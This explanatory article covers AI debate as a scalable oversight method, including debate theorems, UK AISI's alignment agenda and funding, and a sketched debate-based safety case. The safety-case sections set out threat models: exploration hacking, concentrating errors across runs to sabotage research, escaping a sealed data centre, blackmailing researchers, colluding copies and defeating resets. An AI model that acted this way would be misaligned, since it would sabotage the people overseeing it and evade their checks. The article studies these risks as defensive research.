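This protocol removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average over many questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to know how the other will play. In the earlier protocol, Bob's best estimates depend on Alice's strategy in a potentially complicated way, but here he follows the same rule whatever her strategy. Li and colleagues expect training to find such strategies more easily.

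They keep the stability condition, and Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim. Everyone must also agree from the start on how the subclaims determine the main claim, for example that a majority of studies is enough. In real research, the disagreement may be about whether a majority is enough.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ in every layer, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement a number of times proportional to ρ^d. This count includes Bob's predictions of what people would say, so it limits his work as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this limit because it needs very little of the judge's time but requires Bob to go through the entire argument.

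For the argument with 100 subclaims, the bound means that Bob and the judge must check about half of them, whatever the rules of the debate, if they can learn about the subclaims only by asking.

This weakens the hope that a better protocol would make debate work for long, delicate arguments, though the proof leaves some ways around it. The proof treats human judgement as a black box with no structure that the debaters could use. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like computer code, but a weaker assumption about its structure might be enough to avoid the result. They also ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

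*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) examines what is possible with only one prover. According to Li and colleagues, its methods work when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, or when the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of stability. It removes the need for an opponent, but the prover and the judge must agree on the whole computation in advance, whereas in a debate Alice can develop her argument as she goes.

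### Checking an answer and learning to give it

The theorems so far concern games whose rules the players already know. But a model has to learn during training which arguments will convince the judge, and it may never find the winning strategy.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with prover-estimator debate and found little sign of learning. They used questions about long stories and began with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, in both roles. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from the starting model. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

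Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. Their experiment is too limited to establish this. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow and no test included deliberately obfuscated arguments. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant subclaims does not meet the theorem's conditions, so its failure doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does show that the conditions are not easy to meet.

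Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study mathematically how a model would learn to produce an answer. They argue that earlier work largely ignored this question and mostly explained how a judge could check the answer. They also think advanced AI systems are more likely to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people have not learned than by solving problems that require enormous computation.

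Lechner and colleagues model debate as a process in which questions arrive one at a time. A proposer gives an answer, the proposer and a responder argue, and the judge says which answer the debate supports. The debaters know a set of possible judges that includes the actual judge, but they don't know how the actual judge reacts to arguments. They see the verdicts but never learn the correct answers. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers the proposer gives.

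One of their examples has a single question, two possible answers and two arguments, one good and one bad, that the proposer can use with either answer. The judge always reaches the correct verdict when the proposer uses the good argument, but accepts whatever the responder says when the proposer uses the bad one. The proposer has no information about which argument is good, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and changes them only after losing.

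The proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument one time in four. If the responder objects, the proposer loses and tries something else. But if the responder agrees, the proposer wins, has no incentive to change, and gives the wrong answer forever.

Previous theories often score the responder by how many debates it loses in the worst case. In that case, the proposer is always right and has a good argument, so every responder strategy loses every debate. This measure therefore gives the responder no reason to object to a wrong answer rather than agree with it. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the lost debates that the responder could have won. In the example, debaters trained on this measure make at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long they continue.

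In a second example, however, debaters who do as well as possible on this measure can still be wrong half the time, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues define a quantity, the debate learning dimension, that equals the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee not to exceed when their choices involve no randomness. If this dimension is infinite, such debaters cannot guarantee that their mistakes will ever stop, even though the judge can check every answer.

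They suggest that training AI systems to cooperate might therefore be promising. However, their examples are a weak argument for giving up opposition. They constructed the examples to show that a difference is possible, and they assumed that the cooperating debaters want to avoid mistakes. Developers can't assume this about a model that may be misaligned.

Lechner and colleagues remove the assumption that debaters know the judge in advance. Most of their work still assumes that the judge's verdicts are reliable, but they also studied what happens when some are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, a few false labels cause roughly as many extra mistakes in the long run. But in debate, for some sets of possible judges, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times the debate learning dimension, whatever the learning method. If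 the dimension is large, even occasional errors by the judge could train a model to be wrong often.

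## Why does the UK AI Security Institute work on debate, and how?

Some of the theorems about debate, including those for prover-estimator debate, have an author at AISI, but the institute is best known for testing other organisations' models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Around spring 2025, AISI announced in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that it would do and fund more research on safety measures, because it thought models' abilities were quickly outgrowing the measures available.

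Testing can show that a model is able to break into a computer network, but it doesn't make the model safer. It also gets harder as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, points out that AISI's report on trends in frontier AI describes abilities beyond the expertise of its evaluators. This is a version of the problem that debate addresses.

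AISI also studies control, which limits the damage a misaligned model could do. It expects control to become unreliable once models are too capable for human auditors to keep up. Developers would then need models that don't try to cause harm. The alignment team looks for ways to train such models, but AISI doesn't build frontier models, so it depends on developers to adopt the team's recommendations.

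### Looking for the holes in a safety case

The team explained its plan in May 2025 in *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda*. It wants to reduce the risk that AI systems outside human control pursue a course of action that leads to egregious harm. It starts from the position that "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." Debate is one of these mitigations. Nobody could test them on systems past AGI in 2025, so the position was a judgement, but the team could point to known failures such as obfuscated arguments.

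The team's response was to take a promising method and write the safety case that a developer would need if the method worked. Some claims in the case would have little or no support. The team would turn each of these into a question that a specialist in another field could work on, then find and fund people to answer it. For example, a complexity theorist could improve a debate protocol without first becoming an expert on AI safety.

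The team thought researchers needed this kind of map because the value of one result often depends on others. For example, a proof about a debate protocol is of little use if the protocol takes too many resources to run. Researchers who don't see these connections tend to choose problems that are mathematically attractive or easy to test, and may neglect more important ones. The team believed the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

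The institute's first full example was a debate safety case. Its four main claims include that training worked and that mostly correct answers are safe enough. One gap is that it doesn't show how to find situations in which a model that seems well-behaved would misbehave. Interpretability researchers can work on this problem while debate researchers assume that someone will solve it.

A commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to succeed but liked that the agenda led to questions useful beyond debate. The commenter doubted that all of these questions could be separated from the larger problem, because a sufficiently detailed account of human error might have to explain almost everything about human judgement, which would make it too hard to formalise before using it. A member of the team proposed starting with a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on some unknown small fraction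 of questions, but conceded that this was still a big assumption about people. Whether the plan works depends partly on how many of the holes are smaller than the original problem.

### Why honesty comes first

The team chose honesty as its first target because many of the ways a misaligned system could do large-scale harm involve deception. A deceptive system could hide the information people needed to stop it. An honest system would be useful even if other parts of alignment remained unsolved, because people could ask it whether a proposed action might cause harm. It could also help with the remaining alignment research without secretly sabotaging it.

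The team also considered honesty easier to study than most other aspects of alignment. Researchers can define it fairly precisely and sometimes check it. Several research programmes already aim at something close to it, including ARC's work and Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero.

The agenda acknowledges that an honest system can still be wrong. Such a system can also mislead people without giving a bad answer. In his talk, Pfau described a model that gives reasonable research advice each time but, over many conversations, steers its users away from a line of research it knows about. A developer would need more than honest answers to individual questions to rule this out.

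Debate doesn't aim directly at honesty either. Its theorems are about correct answers, and they guarantee nothing when no one could establish the answer. Suppose a company asks whether a new drug will pass a trial that hasn't begun. An honest model would give its best guess, but UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* warns that under the current theorems "the debate could output anything".

On that page, a list of research questions, AISI asks theorists for a definition of honesty that would cover such cases. Its own first attempt requires that no small computation do much better than chance at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The reasoning is presumably that if a simple check could pick out the wrong answers, the model could have run the check itself, so its errors would not be honest mistakes. A weaker target like this might also let theorists relax the stability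 condition.

### Guarantees about training

The team wants to support claims about honesty with what it calls asymptotic guarantees. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training process yields a stated property given enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network size. For debate, the property is honesty at equilibrium. Developers would still need evidence that training had come close to an equilibrium.

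Pfau presented this as a middle course between testing and full formal verification.

| Approach | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on current models | The model behaves well on the cases tested | Nobody can cover every case in advance, and future models may differ |
| Asymptotic guarantee | Enough training of a certain kind produces an honest model | Real training may not reach the result in the proof |
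| Full formal verification | A particular model never writes code with a hidden backdoor, whatever its input | Probably too hard to achieve |

Relying on tests is hardest to justify when a model might be looking for gaps in them. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises AISI's fund for this research, The Alignment Project, considers provable guarantees appropriate when a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". A test may miss a weakness that a capable system would find, whereas a proof covers every strategy in the game it describes. However, a real system may be able to do things that the game leaves out.

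The team planned to combine proofs with tests of models' behaviour and studies of their internal workings, rather than rely on proofs alone. It also said it was far from being able to write a safety case based on asymptotic guarantees.

One reason is that training might not reach the equilibrium. Theorists can prove that standard training methods find the best solution when the problem is convex (bowl-shaped). Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so it can settle on a worse solution. A model might also keep training stuck at that solution by avoiding behaviour that would earn a higher reward, which is called exploration hacking.

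A second difficulty is that these guarantees usually allow a small error rate. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and a company asks for a million answers, about 1,000 will be wrong. Standard learning theory assumes these errors are scattered at random, in which case most of them might do little damage. The team was worried that a capable model might instead choose which answers to get wrong, and save its errors for the code that controls its own permissions.

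### A rule for theorists, and some who took it up

The team also stated that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize", and two groups of theorists have since quoted this. A result relativises if it remains true when the computation can consult any black box, such as human judgement. This requirement excludes single-prover methods that need the exact code of whatever they check.

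*How to Avoid Debate*, by the MIT theorists Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, accepts the rule but objects to debate's other assumptions. The theory assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, but a developer may be unable to trust either. Supporters of debate would answer that training should produce the truthful debater, because honesty wins the game, but none of the theorems proves that training will do this.

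Chen, Kalai and Xi think it natural to require that a result hold even if some of the human answers behind it are wrong, and most of their single-prover methods require this. People make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. If a result would stay the same with 5% of the answers wrong, it can be false only if more than 5% are wrong, and checking 60 at random then gives about a 95% chance of finding a wrong one.

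*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) made the checking more efficient by relying on developers' control of the machine that runs the model. The checker saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model has no memory of its first answer, so it can't adjust the second to fit. The method fails if the model can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't restore.

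They tried it on computations that consulted a small digit-recognising network, similar to the judge in the 2018 experiment. The largest computation used about 67 million of the network's answers, and the checker typically had to look up only about 76 of them. They aimed for less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. So few checks can achieve that only if the result would stay the same with about 30% of the answers wrong, and in many real tasks, fewer wrong answers would change the result.

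These papers are early evidence that the team's way of stating the problem can interest specialists outside alignment. They also show that such specialists may prefer replacing debate to improving it.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project, its fund for outside researchers, on 30 July 2025 and accepted applications until 10 September, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. The fund began with more than £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year.

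The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British public funding bodies. By the time AISI announced the awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute had helped raise total funding to £27 million. AISI does not list Google DeepMind as a backer, although Google DeepMind also works on debate.

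Applicants could ask for money, computing credits and help from AISI's researchers. AISI judged the proposals on their relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on the team behind them. Applicants did not have to use debate or any other particular method, but two of the suggested research areas covered debate at length. The table lists some of the questions from those two areas.

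| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Complexity theory | Can debaters answer each other's objections again, which prover-estimator debate gave up, without bringing back obfuscated arguments? |
| Complexity theory | Can a protocol reward honesty while giving the players less computing power? |
| Complexity theory | How can anyone tell whether several pieces of evidence really come from one source? |
| Reinforcement learning | How well does prover-estimator debate, or a similar protocol, work with existing language models? |
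| Reinforcement learning | If developers train one debater further against a fixed opponent, does the opponent start losing, which might mean that a debater had been holding back? |

The question about evidence matters for stability because ten studies that use the same faulty data can all fail together. AISI adds that human judges may make this worse because they tend to have similar biases.

*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, which sets out UK AISI's reinforcement learning questions, acknowledged that as of 2025 researchers had found it hard to show that debate helped beyond a minimal two-turn exchange, even with frontier models. AISI therefore also asked for experiments that could detect an effect in smaller models, so that more researchers could afford to run them.

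One question on the complexity theory list was whether prover-estimator debate used the right definition of stability. The team was right to ask, since Chen, Li and Xun later changed that definition when they repaired the main theorem. But *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* credits other funders for the work of two of these theorists: a Coefficient Giving grant for Li and an institute of the US National Science Foundation for Xun.

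### What the first awards paid for

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, they received an average of about £450,000 each.

None of the three projects that AISI describes in its announcement studies debate. The closest is LawZero's Scientist AI, in which one part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning. They act as a prover and a verifier rather than as two opponents competing for a judge's verdict. Another project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems, including to the question of what a system should remember or forget. In the third, physicists and neural network researchers at Stanford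 are developing a training method whose results are easier to predict.

Stanford's management science and engineering department describes two more awards, one for a mathematical model of how training produces a dangerous misaligned system and one for a study of the data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Neither is about debate. Five projects are too few to show how much of the fund went to debate, but they show that AISI was paying for much more than repairs to its debate safety case.

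The Australian government has also funded work on debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) credits a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute and funding from Australia's industry department. The department is a partner in the British-led Alignment Project, but the paper's acknowledgement describes Australian funding, not an award from the project.

AISI first expected to accept more applications in summer 2026, as it said in *Our priority research areas*. By August, *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

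### Debate's place in the team's work

Even in 2025, when most of the alignment team's published work was on debate, AISI's pages described it as one method among several. The spring 2025 announcement listed debate alongside formal approaches to interpretability and guarantees about a model's worst behaviour. In the May agenda, the team also planned to write safety cases for automated alignment, where AI systems do some of the alignment research.

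When the Alignment Project opened, UK AISI explained that many of the project's questions concerned debate because the team and its collaborators had worked on it. AISI said the extra detail did not mean that debate mattered more than other areas, and it hoped to develop those areas equally. On its complexity theory page, AISI still called debate "among the most promising candidates" for scalable oversight, but said that every existing protocol was inadequate in some way.

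Research on debate continued after the agenda. In February 2026 Irving, Brown-Cohen and four co-authors published another theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, and the corrected proof for prover-estimator debate followed in July. Meanwhile David Demitri Africa, an AISI researcher, offered a project through SPAR, a research mentoring programme, that needs no debaters or judge. It aimed to make a model's attention patterns more consistent so that the model would be less likely to flatter users or give in to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Because Irving and Pfau have left, the institute's recent theoretical papers are weak evidence of what the remaining team will do next.

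## How would a safety case based on debate work?

In May 2025 Buhl and colleagues set out an argument a developer could make for the safety of a system trained by debate. They called it a sketch because the system was hypothetical and much of the evidence did not exist. AISI researchers had already sketched safety cases based on inability and on control, but the debate sketch was the first whose central evidence was theory about training. In a forum version of the paper, AISI explained that this approach drew partly on other industries, where a safety case should include an account of how the system works.

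The sketch remains hypothetical. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

### An AI researcher in a sealed data centre

Suppose an AI company has a model that is slightly better than people at AI research and wants to use it for that work. Buhl and colleagues imagine two copies of the model with different jobs.

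One copy, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, such as which information a computer-operating AI should keep ready for reuse. The agent has a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, to run any experiments it likes on the data centre's computers. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre before the next question. Answering each question would have taken a person roughly 5 to 15 days in 2025, excluding experiment run time.

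The other copy, the oracle, answers developers' questions and helps them plan research. It can't run code, and the developers log and monitor its conversations. Neither copy handles questions that call for value judgements, partly because the authors expect people to be less biased about technical questions.

The main danger they consider is sabotage. The agent might fake data, set up a misleading experiment, or put false claims or faulty code in its paper. If the paper were about safety, the company might rely on it when deciding whether to release a more powerful model, so the agent could contribute to a disaster without leaving the data centre.

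It could also hide malicious code in its output or escape from the data centre. Buhl and colleagues list these two dangers but work out the argument only for sabotaged papers. Even if their sketch were finished, a developer would need a separate argument for the oracle, which might manipulate or blackmail researchers, mislead them, or make them worse at their jobs by encouraging them to depend on it. The developer would also have to show that the two copies could not secretly work together.

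### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams, which let a critic trace each claim to its evidence. Buhl and colleagues use a notation called claims, arguments, evidence. The table shows its main elements, using as an example their question of whether people can judge the final step of a debate.

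| Element | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the developer must show | People rarely make systematic mistakes about the final subclaims |
| Evidence | Gives data, a calculation or a proof | Results of trial debates on mathematics questions with known answers |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence is enough | People who judge mathematics debates well should also judge research debates well |
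| Defeater | States a possibility that would undermine the evidence | Skill at judging mathematics may not carry over to questions with no known answer |

An argument can also split a claim into narrower ones, but then the developer has to show that the narrower claims cover everything. For example, Buhl and colleagues split the claim that the agent can't cause unacceptable harm into three claims, one each for false papers, malicious code and escape. They add a side-claim that there are no other dangers, which a developer would support by consulting experts on possible threats.

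They leave the evidence box blank where they have no evidence. They treat each claim as either true or false to keep the diagram readable, but they say a real safety case should use probabilities.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In their view, most AI safety cases argue that a finished system is safe to deploy because the developer can't find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing was only one step. A proper safety case covers a system from the start of development until its retirement.

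This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to safety cases based on tests. Two of the sketch's four main claims are about how the developer trained the system, and a third is about training it further while it is in use. But Buhl and colleagues start from a model already pre-trained on text, and don't ask whether different pre-training choices could have made it safer.

### The four claims

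| Claim | Main evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium. | A proof that suitable debaters exist, and signs that training has found them |
| 2. Close to an equilibrium, the system is rarely wrong. | A proof that debate gives the same answers as a full examination of the arguments, and evidence that such an examination would find the truth |
| 3. The system stays nearly as accurate while it is in use. | Evidence that developers have set up continued training properly |
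| 4. The setting can tolerate the remaining errors. | An analysis of how many bad actions serious harm would take, and a calculation of how many the agent can commit |

Together, the first two claims put a limit, ε′, on the share of answers and actions that are wrong at the end of training. The third allows for a slightly higher limit, ε, during use. The fourth is about whether ε is low enough. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an unintentional mistake and a lie both count towards the error rate.

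### Claim 1: training has reached an equilibrium

Training can come close to an equilibrium only if a suitable pair of debaters exists among the models a developer could afford. Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof that the estimator needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover.

The developer then has to show that training has converged. The evidence would be that further training brings diminishing gains and that the system's outputs look at least roughly reasonable. But this shows at most a local equilibrium, where no small change to a model would improve its results. A debater that always attacks its opponent's statistics might gain nothing by attacking them slightly differently, yet win far more often if it learned to check the code. At a global equilibrium, no debater could do better by changing its strategy, even completely.

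A commenter on UK AISI's forum post expected that more training would always make the debaters measurably better. If so, developers could not wait for the gains to level off and would need another way to decide when the debaters were good enough.

The step from a local equilibrium to a global one has little support. As weak evidence that training can find a global equilibrium in a reasonable time, Buhl and colleagues note that computers can quickly solve games small enough for someone to list every strategy in a table. Debate in ordinary language has far too many strategies to list. Buhl and colleagues also suspect that training might be slow because a model would have to turn knowledge it picked up from many examples into explicit arguments, which could be very long.

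If training stopped short of a global equilibrium, they thought the most likely cause would be exploration hacking, where a model avoids strategies that training would reward. They called this "mostly a hunch" and listed no evidence for it. Training might also get stuck by accident, and they had no good evidence against that. A very capable model might manipulate how training changes it, but they assumed that a slightly superhuman one could not. To rule out exploration hacking, the developer would need exploration guarantees, which nobody knew how to provide.

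### Claim 2: debate imitates an ideal process

Developers can't check the system's answers against correct ones, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process, M. They think M would usually give correct answers, but no one could run it in practice.

M works through the full tree of arguments about a question.

1. It writes out every possible way to break an answer into subclaims.
2. It breaks down each subclaim in the same way, until the pieces are simple enough for a person to judge.
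3. It asks a judge, or a model imitating one, about every piece.
4. It combines the verdicts to decide whether the answer is correct.

A single breakdown with five layers and ten subclaims for each claim would give the judge 100,000 final subclaims. Judging them at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work for one question, and M would also go through every other possible breakdown.

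Debate is a shortcut to M's answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two debaters, an author and a critic, arguing about a large change to a program. The critic says that one function gives a wrong result, and the author defends it by tracing it step by step. The critic then disputes one step, which uses code from a shared library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to check which version the company runs. M would have examined every other function too, but a good critic will already have picked the point most likely to win.

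Buhl and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go, which follows only one of the many possible sequences of moves but is still evidence of which player is stronger.

The second claim therefore requires that debate give nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers usually be true. Either requirement can fail without the other. If an argument hides one false subclaim among 100, M finds it by checking all 100, but the debaters may miss it, in which case debate and M give different answers. If the judges share a bias, debate and M may agree on the same wrong answer, since both rely on those judges.

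For the first part, Buhl and colleagues wanted a proof. They expected it to come from prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved a result of this kind for stable arguments. Because training only comes close to an equilibrium, debate would imitate a version of M in which the probabilities of the subclaims are slightly off. If the argument is stable, these small errors don't change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues did not yet know how to show that real research questions have stable arguments, so they left that evidence box blank too. They thought instability would make debate less useful but not unsafe.

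The second part depends on whether a tree of arguments can lead to a false conclusion even when every judge is careful. Suppose the agent argues that a model is safe because it passed the company's tests, and that anyone can use a safe model without supervision. "Safe" means that the model passed the tests in the first subclaim, but that it will cause no harm in the second. If each judge sees only one subclaim, both may be accepted, although together they don't show that the model can be used without supervision. The cross-examination rule that OpenAI tried in 2019 would help to catch this, but prover-estimator debate has no such rule. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two.

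M may also miss truths that nobody can defend step by step, a problem Google DeepMind's plan mentions too. This would limit the questions debate can answer, but the paper treats it as a smaller concern than a persuasive argument for something false.

Human judges can also make mistakes. In the sketch, a model imitates them, so the developer must show that people are usually right and that the model usually agrees with them. If people were wrong about 2% of the final subclaims and the model disagreed with people about 1%, the model could be wrong about up to 3%. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones would not.

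The commenter who doubted that training would level off also questioned whether M finds the truth at all. Reasonable judges might produce reasonable results in a small tree but strange ones in a tree of nearly unlimited size. This would be hard to test, because nobody can run M on a difficult question. Researchers could run it on small questions with known answers, but they would then have to argue that it keeps working as the tree grows.

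### Claim 3: the system stays accurate in use

A system that is accurate at the end of training may not stay accurate in deployment, so Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train it throughout deployment.

Debaters argue about every answer the oracle gives and every action the agent takes. They might debate whether an answer is true or whether an action is the right next step in the research. Every k steps, the developer retrains the model on the results, using the same rewards as before. If the model starts to behave worse in ways that debate can detect, it loses rewards and training should correct it.

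The evidence for this claim would mostly be about engineering. The developer has to retrain often enough and make sure every copy of the model receives the updates. It also has to decide what counts as one action, which Buhl and colleagues leave open. An action could be a single command or an entire experiment, and both the error rate and the value of k depend on the choice.

### Claim 4: the setting is low-stakes

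Correcting mistakes afterwards is good enough only if the first few do little damage. Christiano (2021), in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. He measures this with three quantities:

- **ρ** is the most that a single decision can cost, if the system behaves perfectly afterwards. It has nothing to do with the ρ in the definition of stability.
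- **k** is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions.
- **T** is the total number of decisions.

The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, within O(ρk√T), meaning at most a constant multiple of ρk√T.

To see where this comes from, suppose an aligned system takes over after the real system's first decision. The company's only loss is then the loss from that decision. If the aligned system takes over after the second decision instead, the loss from the second is added. When the real system makes all T decisions, the total is the sum of the losses from each one. If the system never improves, the company could lose ρ each time, or ρT in all. If retraining makes later decisions better, the total can grow much more slowly, in proportion to the square root of T.

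This assumes that developers can reward every decision correctly. Some debate verdicts would still be wrong, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term, making the bound O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The table shows both terms, without constant factors, for an invented case in which one decision can cost at most £1, retraining takes ten decisions and debate misses 1% of errors.

| Decisions (T) | Worst loss without learning (ρT) | Loss while learning (ρk√T) | Loss from errors that debate misses (ρε′T) |
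|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £10,000 | £1,000 | £100 |
| 1 million | £1 million | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 100 million | £100 million | £100,000 | £1 million |

Up to a million decisions, most of the loss comes from the delay in learning. After that, errors that debate misses cause more loss than the delay does. Retraining never removes these errors, so the longer the company uses the system, the more it depends on debate being accurate.

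The bound provides little assurance if ρ is large. If one decision could let the agent escape, the developer could not retrain it afterwards. Buhl and colleagues think ρ can be small in their setting because the data centre is offline, the developer resets it, and the agent is only slightly superhuman.

Even in a low-stakes setting, a proof exists only for convex training problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks if training can find an aligned model about as easily as a misaligned one. He thinks a good alignment method would have to show that this condition holds anyway. He also warns that a low-stakes setting can still be risky, because a situation can get worse through many small steps that people don't understand.

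### An illustrative example

The loss in the bound builds up one decision at a time, but sabotage might succeed only after a certain number of bad actions, which Buhl and colleagues call Z. They don't know which errors debate would miss or how harmful those errors would be, so they assume that the agent makes each one as harmful as it can. The developer then has to show that the agent can't take Z bad actions in one run.

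They give no figures, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the agent completes 100 runs of 1,000 actions each with an error rate of 1%, so that 1,000 of its 100,000 actions are bad. Suppose also that producing a convincing false paper takes 40 bad actions in the same run.

| How the 1,000 bad actions are distributed | Most in any run | Sabotaged runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in every run | 10 | None |
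| 40 in each of 25 runs, none in the other 75 | 40 | 25 |
| 1,000 in one run, none in the other 99 | 1,000 | 1 |

The overall error rate is 1% in every row. If each action had an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance of 40 or more bad actions in a given run would be less than one in a trillion. But an agent trying to sabotage the research would concentrate its bad actions in certain runs. It could behave perfectly for 75 runs and still have enough bad actions to sabotage the other 25.

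The developer therefore needs the 1% limit to hold within each run, not just on average across runs. Buhl and colleagues describe three ways to stop bad actions from accumulating: retraining, resets and a final check on the paper.

### Retraining during a run

Suppose the agent starts choosing only bad actions, debate identifies them, and one round of retraining is enough to stop it. If the developer retrains after every 25 actions, the agent takes at most 25 bad ones, which is too few for sabotage. If the developer waits for 200 actions, the agent can take the 40 bad ones needed for sabotage long before the first correction. In practice, one update might only make the behaviour less common, so the developer would need to leave a wide margin.

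Retraining doesn't correct bad actions that debate approves, and in fact rewards them. The second claim is that these are rare across the range of questions the system gets, but they may be common for one kind of question. If debate misses bad actions 1% of the time overall and 5% of the time in one technical subject, a run devoted to that subject could contain 50 of them, which would be enough for sabotage even though the overall rate had not changed.

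The agent might also interfere with the retraining, which takes place while it has free use of the data centre's computers. A commenter on UK AISI's forum post worried that the debaters, the simulated judge or all three together would find a way around the set-up, perhaps by persuading someone to let them out. A co-author agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch, and said the sketch had not emphasised enough that the set-up might fail. The team had spent less time on the fourth claim because they eventually wanted to cover high-stakes settings, where the argument would look quite different. The co-author still expected a period in which outside controls could handle these problems and debate would be important for catching subtler sabotage.

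People could also undermine the set-up. A company under pressure might lengthen the runs or skip a reset, so Buhl and colleagues suggest that it commit to regular outside checks.

### Resets between runs

In the first row of the table, no single run has enough bad actions for sabotage, but any four runs together do. An agent that could save its work might hide a quarter of a plan in the data centre's files during each run and finish on the fourth. Resetting the agent and the data centre is supposed to prevent this by making every run start with nothing saved from earlier runs.

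The agent might interfere with the reset. Separate runs might also coordinate without communicating, because they use the same model and each could work out what the others would do. For example, each run might slant its results in favour of the same unsafe training method. A reset can't prevent this, because the runs don't need to share files.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that retraining may make the agent more capable during deployment, so that sabotage takes fewer bad actions than at the start. If Z fell from 40 to 8 in the example, even ten bad actions per run would be too many. A developer would therefore have to keep re-estimating Z throughout deployment.

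### Repeated debates on the final paper

The paper goes through a stricter check than the individual actions. The developer trains another version of the model, called the checker, to debate questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The developer then holds n debates about the paper and uses it only if it passes every one. A saboteur would have to write a false paper that passes all n debates, using only actions that debate did not flag.

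If each debate had an independent 50% chance of exposing a false paper, the paper would get through ten debates about once in 1,000 attempts. But if each debate also wrongly rejected 5% of sound papers, ten debates would reject about 40% of them.

Repeating a debate is much more useful when the errors in each debate are independent. Another debate can catch an objection that a debater happened to overlook, but a paper that depends on a mistake the judges always miss will pass ten debates as easily as one, because the judges would reject the objection every time.

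The check also does little about the subtle steering that Pfau described in his talk. An agent asked for a good training method might find ten that work equally well and always recommend the one that makes later sabotage easiest. It would say nothing false and do nothing clearly bad, so its behaviour might not count towards Z at all. AISI's follow-up post *Unexploitable search* calls this the exploitable search problem and proposes a competitive game in which, at equilibrium, a hidden purpose would not influence which good solution the AI chooses.

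Misleading research can accumulate even if the agent has no hidden purpose. Three of the sketch's four authors argued this a year later with Aleksandr Bowkis, also of AISI, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper points out that AI agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make similar mistakes. If 100 papers each have a 1% chance of being wrong, a company might expect one bad paper. But if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, there may instead be a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong.

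The company would probably rely on many papers to decide whether its next model was safe, and could become far too confident if it treated them as independent evidence. Bowkis and colleagues think debate may not work for this kind of research because existing protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error.

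## Which parts of that safety case are missing, and what has been tried?

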